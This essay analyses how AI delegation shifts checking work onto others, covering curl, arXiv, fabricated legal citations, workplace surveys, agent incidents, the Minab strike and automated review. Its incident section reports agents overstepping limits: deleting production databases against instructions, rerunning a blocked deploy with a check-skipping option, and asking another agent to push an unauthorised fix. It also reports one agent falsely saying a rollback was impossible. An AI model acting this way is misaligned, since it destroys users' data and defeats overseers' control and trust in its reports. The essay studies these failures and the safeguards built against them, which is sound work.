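A company can change its rules when a developer sends colleagues too much work to review, but open-source projects take contributions from anyone. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the share of reports describing a real flaw had been above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. He had said in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour. If three people spent half an hour each on every report, the maintainers' effort per real flaw would have risen from about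 10 hours to 30.

AI was not the only reason, since Stenberg had classed about a fifth of the reports from the first half of 2025 as obvious AI output. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By April, Stenberg said the junk had stopped, but good reports, nearly all prepared with AI, were arriving in growing numbers. These also need checking, so better AI may add to a maintainer's workload.

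Other projects set stricter limits. In January 2026, the project behind the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outside contributors. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, had banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, but partly over copyright and ethics, so a ban does not always mean that reviewers were overwhelmed.

The preprint server arXiv faces the same problem on a larger scale. Its volunteer moderators check whether a paper belongs there and meets a minimum standard, but they don't review it as a journal would. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reported that moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope, and announced a stopgap limit of two papers a month per submitter from 1 October. Times Higher Education reported 42,152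 submissions for October, a record at the time.

This does not show that the cap failed, because one month is too short to tell whether growth slowed. October has an extra day, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, whereas doubling in two years implies about 3% a month. The cap also restrains only people who submit many papers, so it does nothing about a growing number of people who submit one or two.

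arXiv had already moved some checking elsewhere. In October 2025, its computer science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed them. That saves moderators time, but journals and conferences then have to find the reviewers.

Courts cannot turn filings away so easily. In a 2023 New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca, lawyers for the passenger cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find them, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 490 cases by late October 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026.

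The database counts errors that somebody caught, so it is evidence that the people who filed the documents failed to check them and that the court or the other side did check. Nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed. Looking up a citation takes a lawyer minutes and no special knowledge, so in many of these cases the problem was willingness to check. Checking is harder for people without a lawyer, who made most of the filings in the October 2025 count.

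### Who saves time and who pays

In all of these settings, the sender saves time by delegating, but someone else does much of the checking. This is the conflict of incentives that the formal models describe. In a hypothetical example, a person uses an agent to produce a security report in five minutes, with a 5% chance of a $500 reward. Each report is worth $25 on average to the sender, or $300 an hour. If checking a report takes 90 minutes of maintainers' time at $60 an hour, it costs the project $90 per report, or $1,800 for every real flaw, before it pays any reward.

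The sender would have little reason to improve the report. Checking it for an hour before sending might save the maintainers 90 minutes, but the sender could produce 12 more reports in that hour. If each report required a refundable $30 deposit, a sender with a 5% chance of success would lose $3.50 per report on average, so only people with better reports would gain from sending them.

The institutions have put some of the burden back on the sender. curl removed the reward, arXiv capped submissions by blocking further ones for the rest of the month, and judges impose fines. Fines depend on someone finding the error, while a cap requires no checking but restricts careful and careless authors alike. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents said that when agents write, review and merge a change, the person who requested it is accountable for how it behaves. Holding that person accountable would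 help only if the organisation can trace the errors.

### Other reasons for the growth

Cheaper delegation is only one explanation for the growth in output. Willison suspects that stronger models are a major reason for the rise at Anthropic, where growth steepened after late July. Stronger models can complete work that earlier ones could not, as well as saving effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Hiring explains little of the longer trend, since the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the daily totals for the whole company could also reflect new staff, new tools and agents that start work without being asked each time.

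The other records are also hard to interpret. Research output was growing before AI agents, and some of arXiv's new papers presumably report results that AI helped people obtain sooner. Judges now know to look for invented citations, so they find more of them, and Charlotin may add older cases to the database when he learns of them. Chen and Stratton's comparison of early and late adopters removes trends common to all the software firms, but a firm may reorganise its teams or change its review rules in the same months that it adopts agents.

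A small case at Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents, comes closer to showing the effect of less friction. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, reports that Ona's engineers had waited a median of 2 hours 49 minutes for a first approval. Four weeks after an AI agent began approving low-risk changes, the median wait was 3.8 minutes and the team, still the same size, was deploying three times as often. There was no comparison group, and the team may have released the same work in smaller pieces. The wait also fell because people no longer reviewed the low-risk changes.

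## Workplace studies and surveys

Delivery records and court databases show where some of the checking happens, but they don't capture the informal help colleagues give each other, and they contain little evidence about why people do or don't check. Researchers have studied both by watching people at work and asking them questions.

### Taking on other people's work

Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describe how AI changed work at a US technology company with about 200 employees. The company offered AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. From April to December 2025, Ye observed staff in person two days a week. The researchers also followed the company's internal communication channels and conducted more than 40 in-depth interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations. They don't say how many employees they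 observed.

Staff took on tasks that others used to do. Product managers and designers began writing code, researchers did engineering work, and people in many roles attempted jobs they would once have outsourced, postponed or avoided. They also worked faster and for more hours of the day, often without being asked. Many prompted an AI during lunch or meetings, and some sent a last prompt just before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Ranganathan and Ye attribute this partly to how easy it had become to start a task, which supports the claim that people delegate more when delegating takes less effort.

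Engineers ended up checking much of the added work. They reviewed and corrected what colleagues had made with AI, coached those who were "vibe coding" (describing software to an AI and letting it write the code), and finished their pull requests. Some of this happened in chat threads or brief conversations at someone's desk, so it would not appear in review records. Staff were also running several agents at once and checking their output frequently. Ye told Laura Counts, a writer at UC Berkeley's business school, that constant switching and reduced recovery can impair judgment and increase errors.

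That is a warning about what might happen, because Ranganathan and Ye published no error counts. They also gave no figures for the extra hours or the time engineers spent reviewing, and they had no comparison company. They call the research "in-progress", and no full paper appears to have followed. The study's strength is that Ye watched people work for months, and she says it did not start with a fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it.

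### What Anthropic's engineers handed over

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. If so, they did about 37% more of this work than they would have without Claude (27 ÷ 73). The estimate is rough because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered only five answers, the lowest of which was "0–20%". If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, someone who did no extra work would have counted as 10%.

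Much of the extra work seems to have been low-stakes, such as dashboards, small tools and experiments that were not worth doing by hand. Some of it was testing and documentation, which can make other work easier to check. Delegation can therefore grow while adding less to reviewers' workload than one would expect from the 27% figure.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean without any checking, and others with only a light check. In interviews, they said they tended to delegate tasks that were easy to verify, unimportant or boring. One found Claude "absolutely amazing" when checking the work took much less effort than doing it. This supports the optimistic view that people choose tasks they can oversee.

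However, they also delegated tasks they knew little about if the tasks seemed simple, and it takes some knowledge to tell whether a task is simple. A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose. A newcomer to security would not have had the experience to recognise the problem.

Some engineers also worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Supervising Claude requires coding skills that people may lose by relying on it, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. One respondent worried less about losing the ability to code alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely for important tasks. Some deliberately did tasks without Claude to stay in practice. Others thought they could recover the skills or would never need them again. The colonoscopy studies, which measured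 performance directly, also have conflicting results on whether people lose skill.

The respondents were not anonymous, they worked for the company that makes Claude, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Their answers describe older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Staff said they mostly kept design and planning for themselves, but the share of Claude Code tasks that involved such work had already risen from 1% in February 2025 to 10% in August.

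A later Anthropic survey asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could handle. The Decoder reports that about half chose 30% or more and about 18% chose 60% or more, so its title, *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, overstates the result. AI may also be able to handle a task only with supervision, so the survey doesn't show how much users' willingness to delegate fully has grown.

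### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked a wider range of workers how they handle AI output. They recruited 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples.

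For each task, participants rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with roughly half the odds of thinking critically, which would lower a 50% chance to about 33%. An extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task would raise a 50% chance to about 56%, and an extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output would raise it to about 58%. The evidence for the last two effects is weaker, though both were statistically significant. Akgun and Toker (2026) conclude in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that whether confidence is protective or risky depends on what people are confident about.

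These correlations could have several causes. Confidence in the AI may lead people to check less, but people may also lose confidence because they checked and found mistakes. Some tasks are also so easy for an AI that it makes sense to trust it and check less, as Moray would have pointed out. Lee and colleagues also counted setting clear goals and improving prompts as critical thinking, so the 59% does not measure how often people checked the result.

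Participants also explained what stopped them from thinking critically. Fifty-eight described difficulty inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. One participant said it is hard to tell whether a translation or a mathematical answer is right without knowing the topic. A sales representative with a daily quota had little time to think about the output. These answers show that both obstacles occur in ordinary work, but because they were free-text, the counts don't show which obstacle is more common in general.

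Eleven people said critical thinking about the output wasn't their job. One used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left verification to another part of the team. This can work well if the others know they are the only ones checking, but if they assume the person who generated the text has read it, it may go unchecked.

### Hours saved and hours spent checking

Three surveys published in 2026, each sponsored by a software company, compare the time AI saves with the time people spend making its output usable.

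Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Glean sells a workplace AI platform that gives AI tools access to company information. Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances, had Hanover Research survey 3,200 AI users at large organisations. *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) describes Sapio Research's survey of 1,000 office workers and 400 executives in the United States and Britain for Foxit, which makes PDF software.

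| | Time saved per week | Time lost per week | What the lost time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | 11 hours | 6.4 hours | Supplying context, supervising output and fixing mistakes |
| Workday | 1 to 7 hours for most employees | 37% of the time saved | Fixing poor AI output received from others |
| Foxit, office workers | 3.6 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | Reviewing AI output |
| Foxit, executives | 4.6 hours | 4 hours 20 minutes | Reviewing AI output |

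Workers lost time equal to 37% of the time they saved in Workday's survey, 58% in Glean's and 106% among office workers in Foxit's. The figures differ so much partly because the surveys measure different things. According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, workers spend 2.3 of the 6.4 lost hours giving AI the context it needs. That is part of delegating, so only about four hours are oversight, with 2.2 spent supervising and 1.7 debugging.

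According to the methodology of Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, respondents estimated the time they spent on poor output "received from others", though the report presents the figure as time employees lose to fixing AI output. The figure therefore measures the time recipients spend dealing with flawed work passed on to them, as when the engineers in Ranganathan and Ye's study repaired their colleagues' code.

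Foxit concludes that office workers lose 14 minutes a week by using AI. This small number is the difference between two large guesses, the time respondents save with AI and the time they spend reviewing its work. If some respondents had already allowed for reviewing when they estimated the time saved, subtracting the review time again would count it twice.

Surveys about careless work need equally close reading. Glean says that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", its term for sending out AI work that they have not verified, do not fully understand or cannot defend. But the 69% also includes people who used unapproved tools or blamed AI for their own mistakes, so someone who checked every line could be among them. Glean's narrower results are more useful. It found that 41% sometimes deliver AI work they could not explain if asked, and 12% knowingly send out work they believe is wrong.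 Some of the work delivered by the 41% may still be correct, or someone else may check it later.

The behaviours in the 69% figure were more common among heavy users (82%) than light users (50%). This fits the claim that oversight weakens as delegation grows, but heavy users also have more opportunities to do any of these things at least once. The rate was 74% in organisations that measured only productivity and 64% in those that also measured quality. If the measures caused this difference, checking depends partly on what employers reward, as Huang and colleagues' model predicts, but organisations that measure quality may also differ in other ways. The survey is not fully independent of the study at the technology company, because Ranganathan worked on both that study and Glean's full report, *The Work AI Index 2026*.

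Workday found some evidence that people check AI output more carefully than human work, but its report describes the result in two ways. On one page, 77% of a group of heavily burdened users check it with more rigour than human work. On another, 77% of daily users check it with "the same or more rigor", which could be true of people who check neither very carefully.

### What people cannot report

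Survey respondents can't report errors they missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, many of the participants who left hidden errors in place would presumably have said in a survey that they had checked the work and that it was correct.

People also misjudge their own time. Anthropic acknowledges METR's finding that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. People may misjudge time spent checking too, and remember two hours of reading AI output as one hour or three. Even with accurate hours, we would not know how much of the output they had checked. Glean's 2.2 hours of supervising could be enough for a few simple drafts but far too little for a week of changes to a payment system.

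How much people edit AI output is not a reliable measure of how carefully they check it. The research group Epoch AI reports in *One in five workers delegate work to AI* that workers use 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions. Some of them may have read every word and found little to change, while others may have read nothing. Epoch AI also cautions that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality.

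People also cannot observe what they would have done without AI. An engineer may believe that nobody would have built a dashboard without AI, when a colleague would have built it a month later. Surveying the same people more than once helps to separate changes in behaviour from changes in who uses AI. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed software engineers twice, six months apart, and could match the answers of 95 of them. But they too studied how engineers perceive the effects, and engineers can repeat the same mistakes in both surveys.

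### Spare time without the knowledge to check

Workplace studies are most useful on the question of overload because they show people taking on work they could not do themselves. A designer who uses AI to write code may have time to review it but not know how to recognize a security flaw. Usage records also suggest that lack of knowledge is a problem, since novices had fewer verified successes than more knowledgeable users.

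An engineer can supply the missing knowledge, as at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, but she may run out of time. Suppose ten designers each produce one code change a day with AI, and one engineer needs 30 minutes to check and repair each change. She would spend five hours a day on this work, even though none of the designers is overloaded. If she skips the checks, the changes go to users without review by anyone who understands them. The LeadDev survey suggested that even engineers may not fully understand AI-written code.

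More hopefully, people may learn the new field by working in it. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* presents the wider range of work as an increase in human agency. At Anthropic, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code. One engineer said that testing ideas faster had sped up learning in some areas, and another said that Claude helped with more thorough testing. A senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues asked fewer questions but thought they learned faster from Claude.

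Thirteen participants in Lee and colleagues' survey said they examined AI output to improve their own skills. One studied every correction ChatGPT suggested for an important email, and later emails needed fewer corrections. Microsoft Research describes the evidence on how AI affects critical thinking as mixed, with some studies finding that AI can improve it when used well.

But learning to produce something that works is different from learning to see what is wrong with it. If the designer learns programming mainly from the AI whose code she reviews, she may also learn its mistakes. To test whether staff are learning, an organisation could have engineers record, over several months, how many serious problems they find in colleagues' AI-written changes of similar difficulty. A better model could reduce that number even if the designers had learned nothing, so the designers would also need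 to review some of the changes without AI before the engineers do.

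## Incident reports

Some errors that people miss in delegated work do enough damage that someone finds them later. Incident reports often describe what an agent had access to and what was supposed to stop it, which surveys and usage records rarely do. Some of the tasks had no real check. In other cases, people may have ignored a warning, or the reviewer may not have known enough to see the problem. Checks also sometimes work, but those cases rarely make the news.

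### Rules that nothing enforced

Replit's AI agent builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the agent, which could change his live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing should change, and SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the database anyway. According to the newsletter AI Eng Simplified, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

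Lemkin was paying attention and trying to supervise the agent. But the freeze and the request to see changes were only instructions, and nothing else protected the live data if the agent ignored them.

The agent was also an unreliable source of information about the damage. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, was impossible, but he then found that he could recover the data (Fortune, 2025). Tom's Hardware reports that the agent had rated the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. People who rely on an agent's account of its own mistake may misjudge the damage.

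Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and built a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases limits the damage even when no one is watching the agent, because an agent that ignores an instruction then destroys only test data.

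Nine months later, a similar failure hit PocketOS, which handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for routine work in a test environment. Gizmochina reports that the agent encountered mismatched account credentials, searched the code, found an access token in a separate file and used it to delete a storage volume tied to the production database. The backups disappeared too. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that Crane had written rules prohibiting destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

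The PocketOS agent's deletion took nine seconds. Participants in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment had about as long to notice a fault and often missed it. Someone watching the agent would also have needed to work out what the command would do before it ran, so real-time monitoring probably would not have helped. A token without permission to delete production data would have prevented the damage. Requiring a person to approve the deletion might also have prevented it, if that person had read the request. Backups stored elsewhere would have limited the damage.

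The outage lasted 30 hours. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Crane's account of it drew 4.5 million views, and Jake Cooper, chief executive of the hosting company Railway, helped restore data within an hour. A full reconstruction would probably take weeks, according to the same article. Most customers who lose a database can't count on that much attention from their supplier. Crane blamed "systemic failures", PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports, which seems fair given how many separate safeguards had to be missing.

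### Vague requests at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and deleted them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

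This agent evidently had permission to delete shared work, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the user approved the command. Claude Code asked for approval of such commands by default at the time, so either the user had turned off the prompts, which removed the check, or someone clicked "yes" without noticing the word "delete" or what it applied to. The log entry fits both explanations, which call for different remedies.

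Other entries involve similar guesses. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to a colleague. Another agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal cluster. A third tried to deploy some software and was blocked by an automatic safety check. It then ran the command again with an option that skips the check, which it had the authority to use.

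Anthropic attributes these actions to overeagerness, meaning the agent pursued the user's goal but took steps the user had not authorised. Short requests make this more likely because they leave choices to the agent, such as which branches are old and what counts as cleaning up. In response, Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier to treat anything the user did not specify as unauthorised, so that a vague request to tidy up does not permit a mass deletion.

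### The fix that stopped at review

Another agent at Anthropic investigates technical failures. When an alert goes off, it reads the production logs, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix, but it cannot deploy one. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, lists the agent's three permissions in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*: it can read production logs, write new documents and post in company channels.

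After a model upgrade, this agent used the workplace chat service Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. Nobody had told it to. Its permission to post messages turned out to let it request actions it was not allowed to take itself. The request stopped at a human review gate, where a person must approve a change before it can go ahead.

The gate worked partly because it applied to the change itself, regardless of which agent had asked for it or whether anyone had read the messages between the two agents. But a gate like this depends on the reviewer. Most testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, and one success doesn't show how often reviewers at Anthropic would catch such a request.

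The agent's permissions had been adequate for the previous model but became inadequate when a new one arrived, so its earlier good record would have been a poor guide. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what agents can access and do, including their access to other agents, rather than rely on instructions or on beliefs about what a model can do. Anthropic still allows conversations between agents, which are now normal there, but it logs them and gives each agent its own identity with only the permissions its job requires.

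### The strike on Minab

The highest-stakes case is military. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence platform. One strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157, and Iranian state media reported 182.

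Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Decoder reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in Minab (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). David Petraeus, a retired US general, also said he believes a human made the final call.

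A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how long anyone had to check each target, since analysts can vet a fixed site months before a war. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate. He also said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. If so, making targets easier to find has increased the number of strikes.

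Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, officials knowingly saved time while the risk fell on people with no say in the decision. That would be closer to the formal models than to the psychology of complacency.

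The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, found a lack of knowledge instead. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. Both accounts could be true. An alert that intelligence is old doesn't show what has changed, but acting on it might have. The school would not have been hard to find, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

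The role of AI is still in dispute. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that reliance on Palantir's system contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff working to prevent civilian harm. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Semafor's sources blame people. Its article notes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab was a fixed site the military had already identified. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

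These positions are closer than they sound. Software that draws on outdated records can recommend the wrong site while working as its makers intended, and Palantir and its critics could then describe the same event differently. Only the Pentagon's findings could settle whether that happened in Minab. Investigators submitted the findings to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded their release in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November.

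US personnel reportedly knew within hours that they had hit a school. Finding a faulty code change that quickly would often leave time to undo most of the damage.

Little is public about what the military has changed since. Hudson describes how the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March, while the investigation was under way, a status meant to secure its funding and extend its use. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its pitch to Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that protect civilians, and therefore don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI can make the same error faster if it merely copies what the military already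 does.

### No rate and no comparison

The known cases overrepresent sudden, obvious damage, such as a missing database, and underrepresent the errors people are worst at catching. Even Anthropic, which has access to its own employees' sessions, collected only 52 real examples of overeager actions to test its classifier. In each example, an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it later.

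Selective disclosure further biases the evidence. Lemkin and Crane published their own losses, but other companies may restore a backup and say nothing. Anthropic described its incidents in articles about the safeguards it had built, where a review gate that stopped an agent makes a better example than one that let a bad change through. The records can also be unreliable. The AI-generated summary of the PocketOS case in the OECD's incident monitor attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and doesn't mention the token that made it possible.

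We also can't calculate from these cases how often using an agent leads to a deletion. Suppose reported deletions double in a year while people use agents five times as much. The risk per use would have fallen by 60%, provided that people report the same share of deletions as before. Nobody knows that share, or how many agents have access to a production database.

People also make these mistakes without AI. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted data from the production database after confusing two servers, and customers lost about six hours of data. To tell whether agents make such mistakes more often, researchers would need to compare accidental deletions per thousand tasks by people and agents with the same access.

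The same is true of military targeting. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians.

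The available comparisons don't favour the software, but they are weak. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and recognising objects in an image is a different task from checking whether a known site is still a military base. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, but a change in the number or kind of strikes could also have caused the rise.

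A fair comparison would have to measure both the share of strikes that go wrong and the number of strikes. If AI halved the share that hit the wrong site but led commanders to strike ten times as many targets, they would hit five times as many wrong sites.

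## Evaluations of automated review and redesigned approval

People who answer dozens of approval prompts a day often stop reading them, so asking them to approve more actions may do little to prevent incidents like these. Several companies have instead automated much of the checking and kept human review for the decisions where they expect it to matter most. This extends oversight if the software catches serious errors that people would have missed or had no time to look for. It helps much less if the software makes the same mistakes as the agents it checks, or if people respond by delegating far more.

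### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a series of automatic checks. Some actions pass by rule because they can do little lasting harm. The agent can read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, where the user can inspect and undo the changes. Users can add narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broader rules that would let the agent run almost anything, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from checking.

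Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is itself a Claude model. It starts with a fast yes-or-no filter that is instructed to block when uncertain. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning and may allow it. If this slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

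Anthropic's classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve something, and hides the files and web pages the agent has read because they might contain malicious instructions. One drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

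Anthropic's results from March 2026 show how much each stage contributes:

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the filter would have blocked. In 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts false alarms from 850 to 40. But it also releases some dangerous actions, which raises misses among the 52 real cases from about three to nine.

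With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also leave out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

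Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. Its experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people read that carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic later compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data analysis. A model rated each session's harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Anthropic found serious harm (7 or more) that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with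 manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

The gap is large and appeared at every level of severity, but it could come partly from how the safety systems select sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer. At the published rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly more dangerous per session, despite its lower rate of harm among flagged sessions. Anthropic does not report what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

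Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more delicate systems, where the same mistake does more damage. Many of them had probably written rules that let commands run without a prompt, as almost half of command-line users had by June, so some of the harm under "manual approval" may have come from commands that never triggered a prompt. To settle which mode leads to less harm, Anthropic could randomly assign users to a mode and count the harm across all their sessions.

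Independent stress tests found that auto mode stopped most attacks, but not all of them.

### Automated code review

An agent can write badly broken code without taking any dangerous action, so companies also need to check the code itself. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Clinton says this happened as the company gained confidence in its AI reviewers' findings, after it began requiring the reviewers to prove that each problem was real. The increase suggests more changes now get useful scrutiny, but a comment may concern something minor, and reviewers also comment more when code gets worse.

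Clinton also reports that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai. All of these bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would be a gain. However, the AI reviewers can look up past incidents, which may make old bugs easier to recognise than new ones.

The growth in output could also outweigh the gain from automated checks. Anthropic's engineers now each ship about eight times as much code as they used to. If new code caused incidents at the old rate and the checks caught a third of the bugs responsible, there would still be more than five times as many incidents per engineer as before.

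Anthropic therefore varies the amount of automation with the risk. Some entire codebases require strict human approval, and the company reserves human review for regulated or critical code. Elsewhere, AI reviewers can approve changes, and people later examine a sample of these approvals, weighted towards riskier ones. Other tests check rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another user's data, and can trigger further human review. Similarly, in planning, teams can approve the security of their own project if Claude rates the launch as low-risk.

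Vercel, the web-hosting company whose agent approves low-risk pull requests, tested how much human review of those changes helps. It had found that people approved more than half of its pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. In the test, 671 low-risk changes skipped human review, and Vercel later reverted none of them. People still reviewed another 513 low-risk changes, and Vercel reverted two of those. Chance could easily explain the difference, but human review of these changes seems to have prevented few problems.

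The one incident that led to a rollback during the test came from a change to how the site redirected visitors. According to Vercel, the classifier had rated this change as high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Sending a risky change to a reviewer therefore helps only if the reviewer can find the problem.

### Shared blind spots

Clinton argues that because each of Anthropic's AI reviewers has a narrow job, they do not share biases and blind spots. Different jobs and information should reduce how much their biases and blind spots overlap, but reviewers that run on similar models may still fail in similar ways.

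If three reviewers each miss 30% of serious errors and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of those errors will get past all three. But if there is a fifth of the errors that none of the three can detect, about 20% will get through, even though each reviewer still misses 30% in total. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would hardly help.

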